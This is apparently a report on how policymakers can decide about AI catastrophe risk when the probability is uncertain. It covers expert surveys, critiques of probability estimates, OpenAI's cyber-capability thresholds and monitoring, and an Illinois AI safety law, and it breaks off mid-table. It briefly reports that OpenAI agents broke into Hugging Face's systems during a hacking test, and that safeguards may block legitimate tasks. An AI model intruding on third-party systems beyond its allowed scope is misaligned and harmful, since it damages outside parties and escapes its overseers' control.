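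If she waits for the result, her expected loss in a world where a catastrophe is coming is 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 50, or 28.4 units. In a world where none is coming, she loses only 0.02 units on average, from paying for the measure after a false alarm. At a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, waiting is therefore 0.135 units better than taking the measure at once. At 4 percent, where taking the measure and doing nothing are equally good, waiting is 0.84 units better than either. At 0.1 percent, it is still better than doing nothing, but by less than 0.002 units. So if the test is free and immediate, she should wait for the result even under the conservative rule.

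When the test has a cost, the rules disagree again. If it costs 0.3 units, the liberal rule permits her to wait, take the measure at once or do nothing. Under the regret rule, she should wait, since that limits her greatest possible regret to about 0.3 units. Under the worst-expected-value rule, she should take the measure at once. If the test costs more than 0.84 units, waiting is not the best option at any probability in her range.

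A weaker test may leave her no better able to decide. An alarm brings her whole range above 4 percent only if it is about 42 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when none is. An all-clear brings the whole range below 4 percent only if it is at least eight times as likely when none is coming as when one is. An alarm that is only ten times as likely moves her range to between 1 and 77 percent, and the liberal rule still permits her to do nothing. An official who did not want to act could keep ordering such tests for a long time without having to change her mind.

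Delay is also riskier the more likely a catastrophe is, because the catastrophe might happen before the result arrives. Suppose the good test is free but takes a year, and some share of the risk falls within that year, before the measure is in place. If a catastrophe is 10 percent likely, waiting is worthwhile unless more than about 29 percent of the risk falls within the year. If it is 25 percent likely, waiting is a mistake once that share is above 2.4 percent.

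## Whether anyone knows the probability of an AI catastrophe

The official's range of 0.1 to 25 percent matches a real disagreement. In March 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, reported on two groups who had debated AI risk with each other. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) gives their estimates as 25 percent for the "concerned" group and 0.1 percent for the sceptics, a 250-fold difference. Lohn describes the event in one place as an existential catastrophe and in another as extinction by 2100. An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction, because people might survive but permanently lose control of their future.

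### The published estimates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about a tenth replied. It asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

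The Forecasting Research Institute put a different question to a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it. The experts gave one set of answers for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030, and another for one where it progresses fast enough to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

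For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

| Source | Who answered | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date given | 10% (median), 18% (mean) |
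| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid |
| | | | 2050 | 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid |
| | | | 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

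The official cannot just pick one of these numbers, because she needs a probability and a loss for the same event. A loss of $100 billion is terrible but far short of extinction. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the institute's median expert expects that figure to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. At $70 billion a year, losses from ordinary cybercrime would pass $100 billion in a year and a half.

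The institute's figures for a mass-death catastrophe also depend on how fast AI progresses, so she needs an opinion about that too. Suppose she treats the medians for 2100 as one person's view and ignores any pace between slow and rapid. The probability of catastrophe is then 2 percent plus her credence in rapid progress times 8 percentage points. This exceeds her break-even point of 4 percent if that credence is above 0.25.

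Current and former employees of AI companies have given higher figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50 percent without giving a date. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

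These people may know things that outsiders don't, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few of them because the leading companies now publish less. But they are not a random sample of insiders. Irving was interviewed for a series by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say.

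The wording of a question can also change the answer a great deal. In a survey, AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the answer was 2042. It also asked when every occupation could be automated, and the answer was 2098. One would expect these dates to be close, but they are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts does not know why.

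### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely at all on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They say nobody can justify any particular estimate to a sceptic, whether by citing past frequencies, working it out from a model, or asking for trust in a forecaster's judgment. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability.

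Past frequencies work well for car insurers. An insurer has to choose a reference class, such as drivers in the same city, and estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on the choice, which is good enough for setting premiums. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

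A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. They can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Models of AI require much shakier assumptions, such as that a machine as capable as a human needs about as much computation as a brain, and they still do not cover loss of control.

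The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with training and a good record in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons, they found the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

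Superforecasters have done well on geopolitics, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this makes them reliable on AI catastrophe. We would not believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year, even if she had always called elections correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If they forecast separate sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95 percent sure that the first would score higher on a standard scoring rule.

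That figure overstates the problem because it assumes that the two answer different questions, and that only one question in a hundred is about an event less than 1 percent likely. If they answered the same questions, they would need roughly 100,000, and if all the questions were also about such rare events, roughly 1,000. (These two figures are not from the essay.) But the questions would have to be about things like floods and bank failures, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI.

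Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that averaging many forecasts solves the problem, because the forecasters may share a bias. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They also cite the criticism that AI Impacts' surveys miss people who do not reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. Still, in the latest survey, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave a figure of at least 10 percent. That group was about 4 percent of everyone invited, and the survey cannot show what the people who did not answer would have said.

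Narayanan and Kapoor's last point is that a government, unlike a tipster whose odds a gambler can ignore, has to give people reasons when it restricts their freedom. They think it must not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it used the 10 percent estimate to justify banning companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, people who would have benefited from those models could fairly ask where the estimate came from.

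This is a strong argument against restricting people's freedom on the basis of a number alone. It has less force against a measure that restricts nobody, such as paying for safety research, though taxpayers are still owed an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

### Accountability and confident dismissal

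Numbers do make it easier to hold forecasters to account. An adviser who calls the risk "serious" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 percent. They think this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They use the example to show that people interpret numbers very differently, but if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how much she disagreed with them.

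No one could check a forecast of extinction after it came true, but we can check the same people's nearer forecasts. The institute's median expert gives a 25 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of milestones like this. A good record on them would be some reason to take a forecaster seriously, but not a reason to trust her figure for extinction.

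A reader replied under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty is also a problem for their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader asked, how can they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely? The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but asked whether policies should also do some good if it is high.

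Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in their essay. They think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so they set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They may be right about who has to justify a restriction, but that does not make a low estimate better supported than a high one. If the official cannot know that a catastrophe is 10 percent likely because there is no reference class, she cannot know that it is 0.01 percent likely either.

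Another reader raised a problem that directly affects the official, because her *p* is the probability of catastrophe *without* the measure. We can work out the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody does anything about it, but it is hard to say what doing nothing about AI would mean, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of improving their products.

Forecasters may also allow for what governments will do. Some of the institute's panel doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe is 12 percent likely without the official's measure and 6 percent likely with it, and that there is a 50 percent chance she will adopt it. He will publish a figure of 9 percent. If she uses that figure as *p*, she will underestimate the benefit of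 the measure, because the figure already reflects the chance that she will adopt it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reduces this problem by asking experts about two scenarios. They put 18 of the 24 risks above 10 percent with business as usual, but only five with pragmatic mitigations.

### Lohn's die

Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, thinks part of the trouble is that people ask only for a probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks how likely a star is on the next roll, you might say 1/3, since one of the three faces you have seen has a star. If they ask how much of your evidence guarantees a star, the answer is 1/6, because you know of only one starred face. If they ask how plausible a star still is, the answer is 4/6, because all three unseen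 faces might have stars too.

Lohn represents this kind of evidence with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calls *C* "Belief", but it measures evidence and is not what this report means by outright belief. *Plausibility* is 1 − *N*. He calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which for the die is 1/3.

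Suppose two advisers both tell the official that a catastrophe is 25 percent likely. One has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the other has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], and the formula gives 0.25 for both. The first adviser is like someone who has seen every face of a die and knows that a quarter of them are bad. The second has almost no evidence, and the little he has weighs three to one against a catastrophe. Plausibility is 0.25 for the first adviser and 0.997 for the second. The official would have little reason to pay for more research after hearing from the first adviser, but strong reason to do so after hearing from the second.

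Lohn uses this to suggest how the concerned and sceptical groups might have disagreed. If the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], their probabilities were 0.001 and 0.25, even though they saw equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and differed only over the evidence against it. Lohn does not claim that they actually thought this. The study suggests that they also differed about the case for catastrophe, since the concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct. The sceptics stressed that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

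The triplets explain well why two people who give the same number may not know the same things. The formula for turning them into a probability is harder to accept, because it ignores *I*. Lohn notes that a Bayesian would in effect treat ignorance as an even chance. If we split the second adviser's ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, his probability is about 50 percent instead of 25. And when someone has modest evidence for a catastrophe and none against, [0.25, 0, 0.75], the formula gives an absurd probability of 1.

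Combining experts' estimates raises a similar difficulty. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15 percent confident of a catastrophe and the other 20 percent. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent and on whether the experts' evidence is independent. The last row of the table applies a method he recommends for experts who have read the same evidence.

| What the official assumes | Belief (*C*) | Plausibility |
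|---|---|---|
| The experts have independent evidence for a catastrophe and none against | 32% | 100% |
| They have independent evidence both ways, and she discards the cases where they conflict | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The same, but she counts conflict as ignorance | 3% | 32% |
| They are interpreting the same evidence | 17% | 17% |

In the second row, the chance that both are right about a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03, and the chance that both are right about its absence is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. Discarding the remaining 0.29 leaves 0.03/0.71, or 4.2 percent. This is lower than either expert's estimate of 15 or 20 percent because the rule treats each estimate as evidence that has brought the probability down from one half. If both experts had started at 1 percent and independent evidence had brought them up to 15 and 20 percent, the same reasoning would give about 81 percent.

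Lohn admits that the methods can produce strange and varied results, and that experts who estimate *C* and *N* are still trying to quantify the unknowable. He mainly hopes that the extra questions will help people understand one another. The questions would not settle what the official should do. Given the second adviser's evidence, the probability could be anything from 0.1 to 99.7 percent, so she would still need one of the decision rules for imprecise credences.

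Polls about plausibility need similar care. In Lohn's sense, a claim can be highly plausible just because nobody has much evidence against it. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether an AI that improves itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 percent found this very plausible and another 33 percent somewhat plausible.

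### Could anyone know an exact figure?

Probably nobody knows that the probability of an AI catastrophe is exactly 10 percent, or any other exact figure. On Hawthorne and Stanley's view, a person would have to know that her knowledge as a whole supports that figure. Disagreement alone does not count against this, since an engineer and a superforecaster know different things, and each may be right about what her own knowledge supports. But participants in the 2022 tournament had months to share their evidence and were offered money for persuading others, and few changed their minds. Either some of them misjudged what their shared evidence supported, or it did not support a single number. To know that her own figure was right, a participant would have needed some reason to think she judged the evidence better than the others did.

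On Moss's view, a precise credence is not knowledge if the person cannot rule out a rival figure that is a relevant alternative. An estimate from someone equally skilled who has read the same reports is surely relevant, at least when so much depends on the answer, though a crank's estimate need not be. So this kind of disagreement prevents a precise credence from being knowledge, even if it happens to be correct.

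Agreement would not be enough either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got answers of about 10 percent, the same as the researchers' median. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgments, because the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Researchers who have all read the same few arguments might agree for a similar reason.

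On the third position, disagreement matters because it affects which credence is rational. Suppose the official trusts the concerned group and the sceptics equally. At the midpoint of their estimates, 12.55 percent, the measure gains her 2.1 units. The method in the last row of Lohn's table gives about 1.8 percent, at which the measure loses her 0.55 units. Judging the arguments herself seems better than averaging other people's conclusions, if she is able to do it. But she should then ask why her opinion would be more reliable than those of the forecasters who spent months on the question.

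### Ranges and comparisons

A range is easier to know than an exact figure. But to know that the probability is between 0.1 and 25 percent, the official must be able to rule out everything outside that range, and the published estimates do not allow her to. The ends of the range are themselves estimates from two groups. About a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents gave 25 percent or more, and some superforecasters gave a probability close to zero.

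She does not have to include every published estimate in her range. On Hawthorne and Stanley's view, she can exclude 70 percent within three years if she knows that her evidence comes nowhere near supporting it, and on Moss's view, she can exclude it if she can rule it out as an alternative. Low estimates are harder to exclude, and they matter more to her because she needs to know whether the probability is above 4 percent. To exclude the sceptics' 0.1 percent, she would need to find a mistake in their reasoning, and their disagreement with the concerned group shows only that somebody has probably made one. On the third position, she can have an imprecise credence without knowing that the right figure lies within it, and disagreement is a reason to widen her range.

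People are more likely to know which of two risks is greater than how great either one is. Both the optimists and the pessimists on the institute's panel agreed that faster progress in AI makes a catastrophe more likely, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. On Hawthorne and Stanley's view or on Moss's, someone could know this without knowing the probability of a catastrophe at either speed. Disagreement about the level of risk does little to undermine that knowledge, since both sides accept the comparison, though disagreement about the comparison itself would undermine it more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, so even people who agree that speed is dangerous may not know that a particular way of slowing down is safer.

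A Bayesian can use a comparison whether or not it is knowledge, but a comparison is seldom enough. If the official judges that one of two equally expensive measures reduces the risk more, she can choose that one, but she can't work out from that comparison alone whether either is worth 1 unit.

### "More than negligible" and "it might happen"

Many people would fall back on the weaker claim that the risk is "more than negligible". How weak that claim is depends on the decision. For the official, a risk is negligible if it is below her break-even probability of 4 percent. The median in AI Impacts' survey is above that, but the median superforecaster's figure for extinction is far below it, so she can hardly know that the risk is more than negligible just from what experts have said. If the loss were 4,000 units instead of 50, even the sceptics' 0.1 percent would be above her break-even probability.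 She might then know that the risk is more than negligible, if she could rule out the figures close to zero.

The claim is much safer for smaller disasters. The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The groups disagree about the figure but agree that the risk is worth taking seriously. However, the loss would also be smaller. If it were 5 units instead of 50, the official's break-even probability would be 40 percent, and she would have to decide whether the experts or the public were right.

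On the first two positions, she may rely on the claim that the probability is "more than negligible" only if she knows it. If she does not, she can still cite the survey result that half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey gave at least 10 percent. On the third, she needs only a rational credence above her break-even probability, which she can have while accepting that equally informed people have lower credences.

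Almost anyone can know that a catastrophe *might* happen, if this means only that nothing they know rules it out. Disagreement makes this easier to defend, because a sceptic who denied it would have to know that there will be no catastrophe, which is hard to claim when so many people with the same evidence think otherwise. But the official presumably cannot rule out an alien invasion either, and governments do not spend much on preparing for one. If "it might happen" is the strongest thing she knows, Moss's norm with a liberal rule permits her either to take the measure or not to take it. A Bayesian cannot use this knowledge to choose, since it is compatible with every credence above zero.

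## What the norms imply for AI policy

The official has so far decided alone, with an adviser to tell her what the evidence shows. In most governments, some people read the evidence and others decide. A rule that lets people act only on what they know must therefore specify whose knowledge counts.

### Who has to know

Suppose the adviser has spent a year on technical reports and knows that the probability of a catastrophe is above 4 percent, the official's break-even point. If the norm applies to the official, his knowledge doesn't help her until he shares it. She can then know it on his word, if he is reliable and she has no reason to doubt him. But suppose a second adviser, who seems just as competent, tells her the probability is 2 percent. The first adviser may know where his colleague went wrong and so still know that the probability is above 4 percent, but the official cannot follow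 the argument and so no longer knows it.

I think she is the one who has to know the probability, because the norm is about what a person may treat as a reason, and the reason for the measure is hers. If it were enough for an adviser to know, she could act on the first adviser's figure, even though from her point of view she would be picking one of two experts at random.

Knowledge norms are harder to apply to institutions. Suppose one team in a ministry knows that an AI system can break into a certain kind of software, and another team knows that hospitals use that software, but nobody has put the two facts together and concluded that hospitals are vulnerable. We might say the ministry knew enough to be blamed for a later attack. But it seems wrong to say that it knows enough to act today, because nobody in it is in a position to use the conclusion.

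### Certified claims and working commitments

Assa (2026), in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, offers one account of what it means for an institution to know a risk claim. He distinguishes *assurance-grade knowledge*, which is solid enough for a board to sign or a regulator to rely on, from a *working commitment*, a disciplined decision to act on a claim before anyone can certify it.

The definitions use the set of possible states of the world that count as relevant under the institution's standards. The institution knows a claim if it is true in all of those states, and has not ruled it out if it is true in at least one. In one of Assa's examples, a bank's current model puts a measure of its extreme losses at 112, above a threshold of 100, while a rival model puts it at 96. The bank does not know that the measure exceeds the threshold, even if it does, but has not ruled this out.

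Whatever an institution knows is true, because knowledge requires the actual state to be in the set. A working commitment does not have this requirement, so it can be false. Suppose no banks are failing now, but a chain of failures occurs in both stress scenarios a supervisor uses. The supervisor can adopt the chain of failures as a working commitment and demand larger reserves without claiming that any bank is failing.

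Assa writes about banks and floods, but the definitions also apply to the official's problem. Suppose her ministry treats three estimates of the probability of catastrophe as relevant: 0.1, 10 and 25 percent. The claim that the probability is above 4 percent is true on two of them. The ministry therefore does not know the claim and has not ruled it out, but can adopt it as a working commitment by planning around the two higher estimates.

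This kind of knowledge is very demanding. In Assa's flood example, an area does not count as known to be flood-critical even if 92 percent of the nearby states are. An institution also cannot fully check whether it has such knowledge, because if a certified claim is false, the institution never knew it, however careful the certification was. The official can check that the certificate is signed, but she has no separate way to check that the claim is true. In practice, a rule for institutions will have to depend on whether a claim has passed the right procedure, which is closer to requiring justification than knowledge.

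A working commitment, by contrast, may be too easy to acquire. If the supervisor had added a third scenario in which all the banks survive, the commitment would disappear. The definition allows a ministry to plan only around scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe, or only around scenarios in which it doesn't. The ministry needs reasons for its choice of scenarios, and people who accept a knowledge norm will ask whether it knows those reasons to be true.

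The framework is more useful for describing how institutions go wrong. Assa gives a formula for mistaken reliance, in which one unit acts as if another unit has certified a claim when that unit has not. If the adviser writes "20 percent" as a rough guess and the official's office copies it into a speech as an established figure, each may think the other has checked it.

Assa also explains why an institution cannot certify all its own gaps. A bank cannot know that "our model understates losses and we do not know that it does", because if it knew the first half, the second half would be false. He proposes a separate audit register, where an institution can record such a gap and assign someone to deal with it without vouching for the claim.

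### The burden of proof

Suppose again that the official's live estimates run from 0.1 to 25 percent. If the ministry can neither certify nor rule out that the risk is high, what it should do depends on which claim the rules require someone to know.

| Rule | What someone must know | Result for the official |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict only if the danger is established | The probability is above 4 percent | No measure |
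| Do without the measure only if safety is established | The probability is below 4 percent | The measure |
| Maximise expected utility on a rational credence | Neither | The measure at a credence of 0.2, no measure at 0.02 |

The evidence is the same in every row. The first two rules differ only over who loses when a question stays open, which lawyers call the burden of proof. The knowledge norm favours neither rule, since it applies to the reasons for doing nothing as much as to the reasons for acting. A government that adopts one of these rules cannot defend its choice just by saying that people should act only on what they know.

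The third position replaces the burden of proof with a threshold, which for the official is a credence of 4 percent. A rule that requires danger to be established in effect raises this threshold a long way, and one that requires safety to be established lowers it almost to zero. Either rule can be reasonable if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as Rudner argued about accepting hypotheses.

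A Bayesian can still have a reason to assign a burden of proof, because the burden affects who looks for evidence. A company can test its own AI system more easily than a government can, but it may be better off not testing if the government has to prove that the system is dangerous. If the company has to show that the system is safe, it has a reason to run the tests and publish the results.

### "We cannot rule it out"

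OpenAI's decisions in 2026 about its models' hacking abilities show how this works inside a company. None of the documents discusses knowledge norms, so linking the decisions to those norms is an interpretation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and it then needs safeguards before release. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It then also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

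OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* states that this coding model does not reach High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the next version was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. The model had passed three sets of tests, in which it solved hacking puzzles, exploited flaws in real web applications and carried out long attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient. The simulated network, for instance, had no defenders who might have interrupted an attack.

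Under this policy, a model that fails any of the tests does not count as High. If it passes them all, it gets the safeguards even though its status is still undecided. So the company can restrict a model without anyone knowing that it is dangerous.

But OpenAI did know that the model had passed the tests, and on Hawthorne and Stanley's view it could properly cite that fact as its reason. Passing is also stronger evidence that the model is High than the phrase "cannot rule out" suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI thought before testing that the model was 10 percent likely to be High, that every High model passes, and that one in five other models does too. After the model passed, the probability would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 percent. OpenAI could also have said "we cannot rule it out" before running any tests, when the probability was 10 percent.

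It is less clear that OpenAI could rule out High for the earlier model. The framework treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be High, but the two models scored 87 and 90 percent on the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency. Other results may have separated them more clearly, but if OpenAI had applied "cannot rule out" strictly, the earlier model might have qualified too. OpenAI must have considered some possibilities too remote to count, much as Moss's view requires people to rule out only relevant alternatives.

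On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) used the same words, saying the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was Critical. OpenAI introduced stricter controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a smaller version of the same rule. If the system that monitors its models raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

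OpenAI was arguably less strict in August than in February. In February it applied the High safeguards in full to a model that might be High. In August it let some work continue on a model that might be Critical, although the framework calls for a halt at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, or that its new controls were the required safeguards. But a company that both writes the safeguards and judges whether they are adequate can end the halt whenever it chooses.

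By 1 September, OpenAI had its evidence and classed Astra as Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. Under a rule that required established danger, OpenAI could have kept developing Astra for those 25 days without the stricter controls. Some of those controls would have been justified anyway by a separate incident that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test.

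OpenAI came to know that Astra had a certain capability. Its August and September announcements do not give a probability that the model will cause severe harm, and the policy did not require one.

After classing Astra as Critical, OpenAI had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for release. It believes they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, and further layers of monitoring are meant to catch what gets through. But OpenAI does not say how small the remaining risk has to be. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar complaint about the 2025 framework, which generally does not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI has to make the case for release, but without such a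 standard we don't know what would be sufficient.

### The case for proving danger first

People who think the burden should fall on those who want to restrict AI can point to the drawbacks of OpenAI's caution. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI also expects them to slow down people looking for flaws to fix. Its safeguards in February probably affected users less. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sends suspicious requests to a less capable model, and that it expected this to affect very few users.

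OpenAI was restricting its own product, but a government that followed the same rule would be restricting other people. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes those people reasons they could not reasonably reject. "We cannot rule out that you are dangerous" is a poor reason to give a company that has done nothing wrong, especially if no evidence could change the government's mind.

People can also easily invent dangers that nobody can rule out. Someone might claim that an AI system will discover how to poison the world's oceans, and no developer could prove otherwise. Taken strictly, a rule against doing anything that might be catastrophic even forbids the precautions it is meant to require. If OpenAI withholds Astra, it cannot rule out that attackers will find a flaw in hospital software that Astra would have helped someone repair, so the rule would forbid both releasing the model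 and withholding it.

OpenAI's framework contains a partial answer to this. To decide which risks to track, the company asks whether a capability has a plausible causal path to severe harm, and whether tests can measure the capability. The harm must also be something people could not already cause without advanced AI, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

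I think the requirement of a test matters most, because a developer can meet the burden of proof by showing that its model fails the test. Without such a test, asking the developer to prove safety amounts to a ban.

The drawback is that some serious risks are hard to test for, so a company that waits until it can measure a risk may first learn of it from an incident. The framework does not fully track a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI listed this as an area for further research, though it required a report on safeguards against misbehaviour for any model that reached High in another category. About a year later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed something close to this ability.

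Assa thinks the answer depends on severity. He argues that for risks such as the failure of critical infrastructure, even a weak inability to rule out the outcome may justify precaution. This is plausible for risks that have passed a filter like OpenAI's. Without such a filter, Assa's view makes invented risks more of a problem, because someone who invents a danger can also invent its size. If someone claims that a catastrophe would cost 2 million units, a measure that costs 1 unit and halves the risk breaks even for the official at a probability of one in a million.

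### Audits and incident reports

Some policies avoid much of this dispute because they require little knowledge about the probability of harm. Illinois adopted one in 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The governor signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It draws on similar laws in California and New York. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework. They will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

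The law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which the Californian and New York laws do not. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes them as compliance audits for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

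A company can report an incident if it knows that the incident happened, and an auditor can do her job if she can find out whether the company followed its rules. Neither needs an opinion about the probability of catastrophe. The legislators who voted for the law needed only to think that the information would be worth collecting. In the findings of another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, legislators described reporting as a way for the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge.

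Companies do have to consider probability when they assess their own risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This standard seems to require more than an inability to rule the harm out, but less than established danger. Developers still have to judge when a risk is material, and an audit finding that a developer followed its framework does not show that the framework is any good.

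An audit could also hold a company to the burden of proof it sets for itself. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law requires developers to implement their frameworks as well as publish them. If a framework requires safeguards whenever the company cannot rule out a capability, an auditor could presumably check whether the company applied them.

### Three policies compared

The official's arithmetic shows how much more someone would have to know to justify a long pause in AI development. The costs and effects in the next table are invented. The pause costs 5 units and halves the risk. The restrictions are her original measure, which costs 1 unit and halves the risk, but she now applies it only if a test finds that a model has dangerous capabilities. The chance of that is one in five, so the expected cost is 0.2 units. The test catches four fifths of the risk. Audits and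 incident reports cost 0.02 units and remove a twentieth of the risk.

| Policy | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability, loss of 50 | Break-even probability, loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
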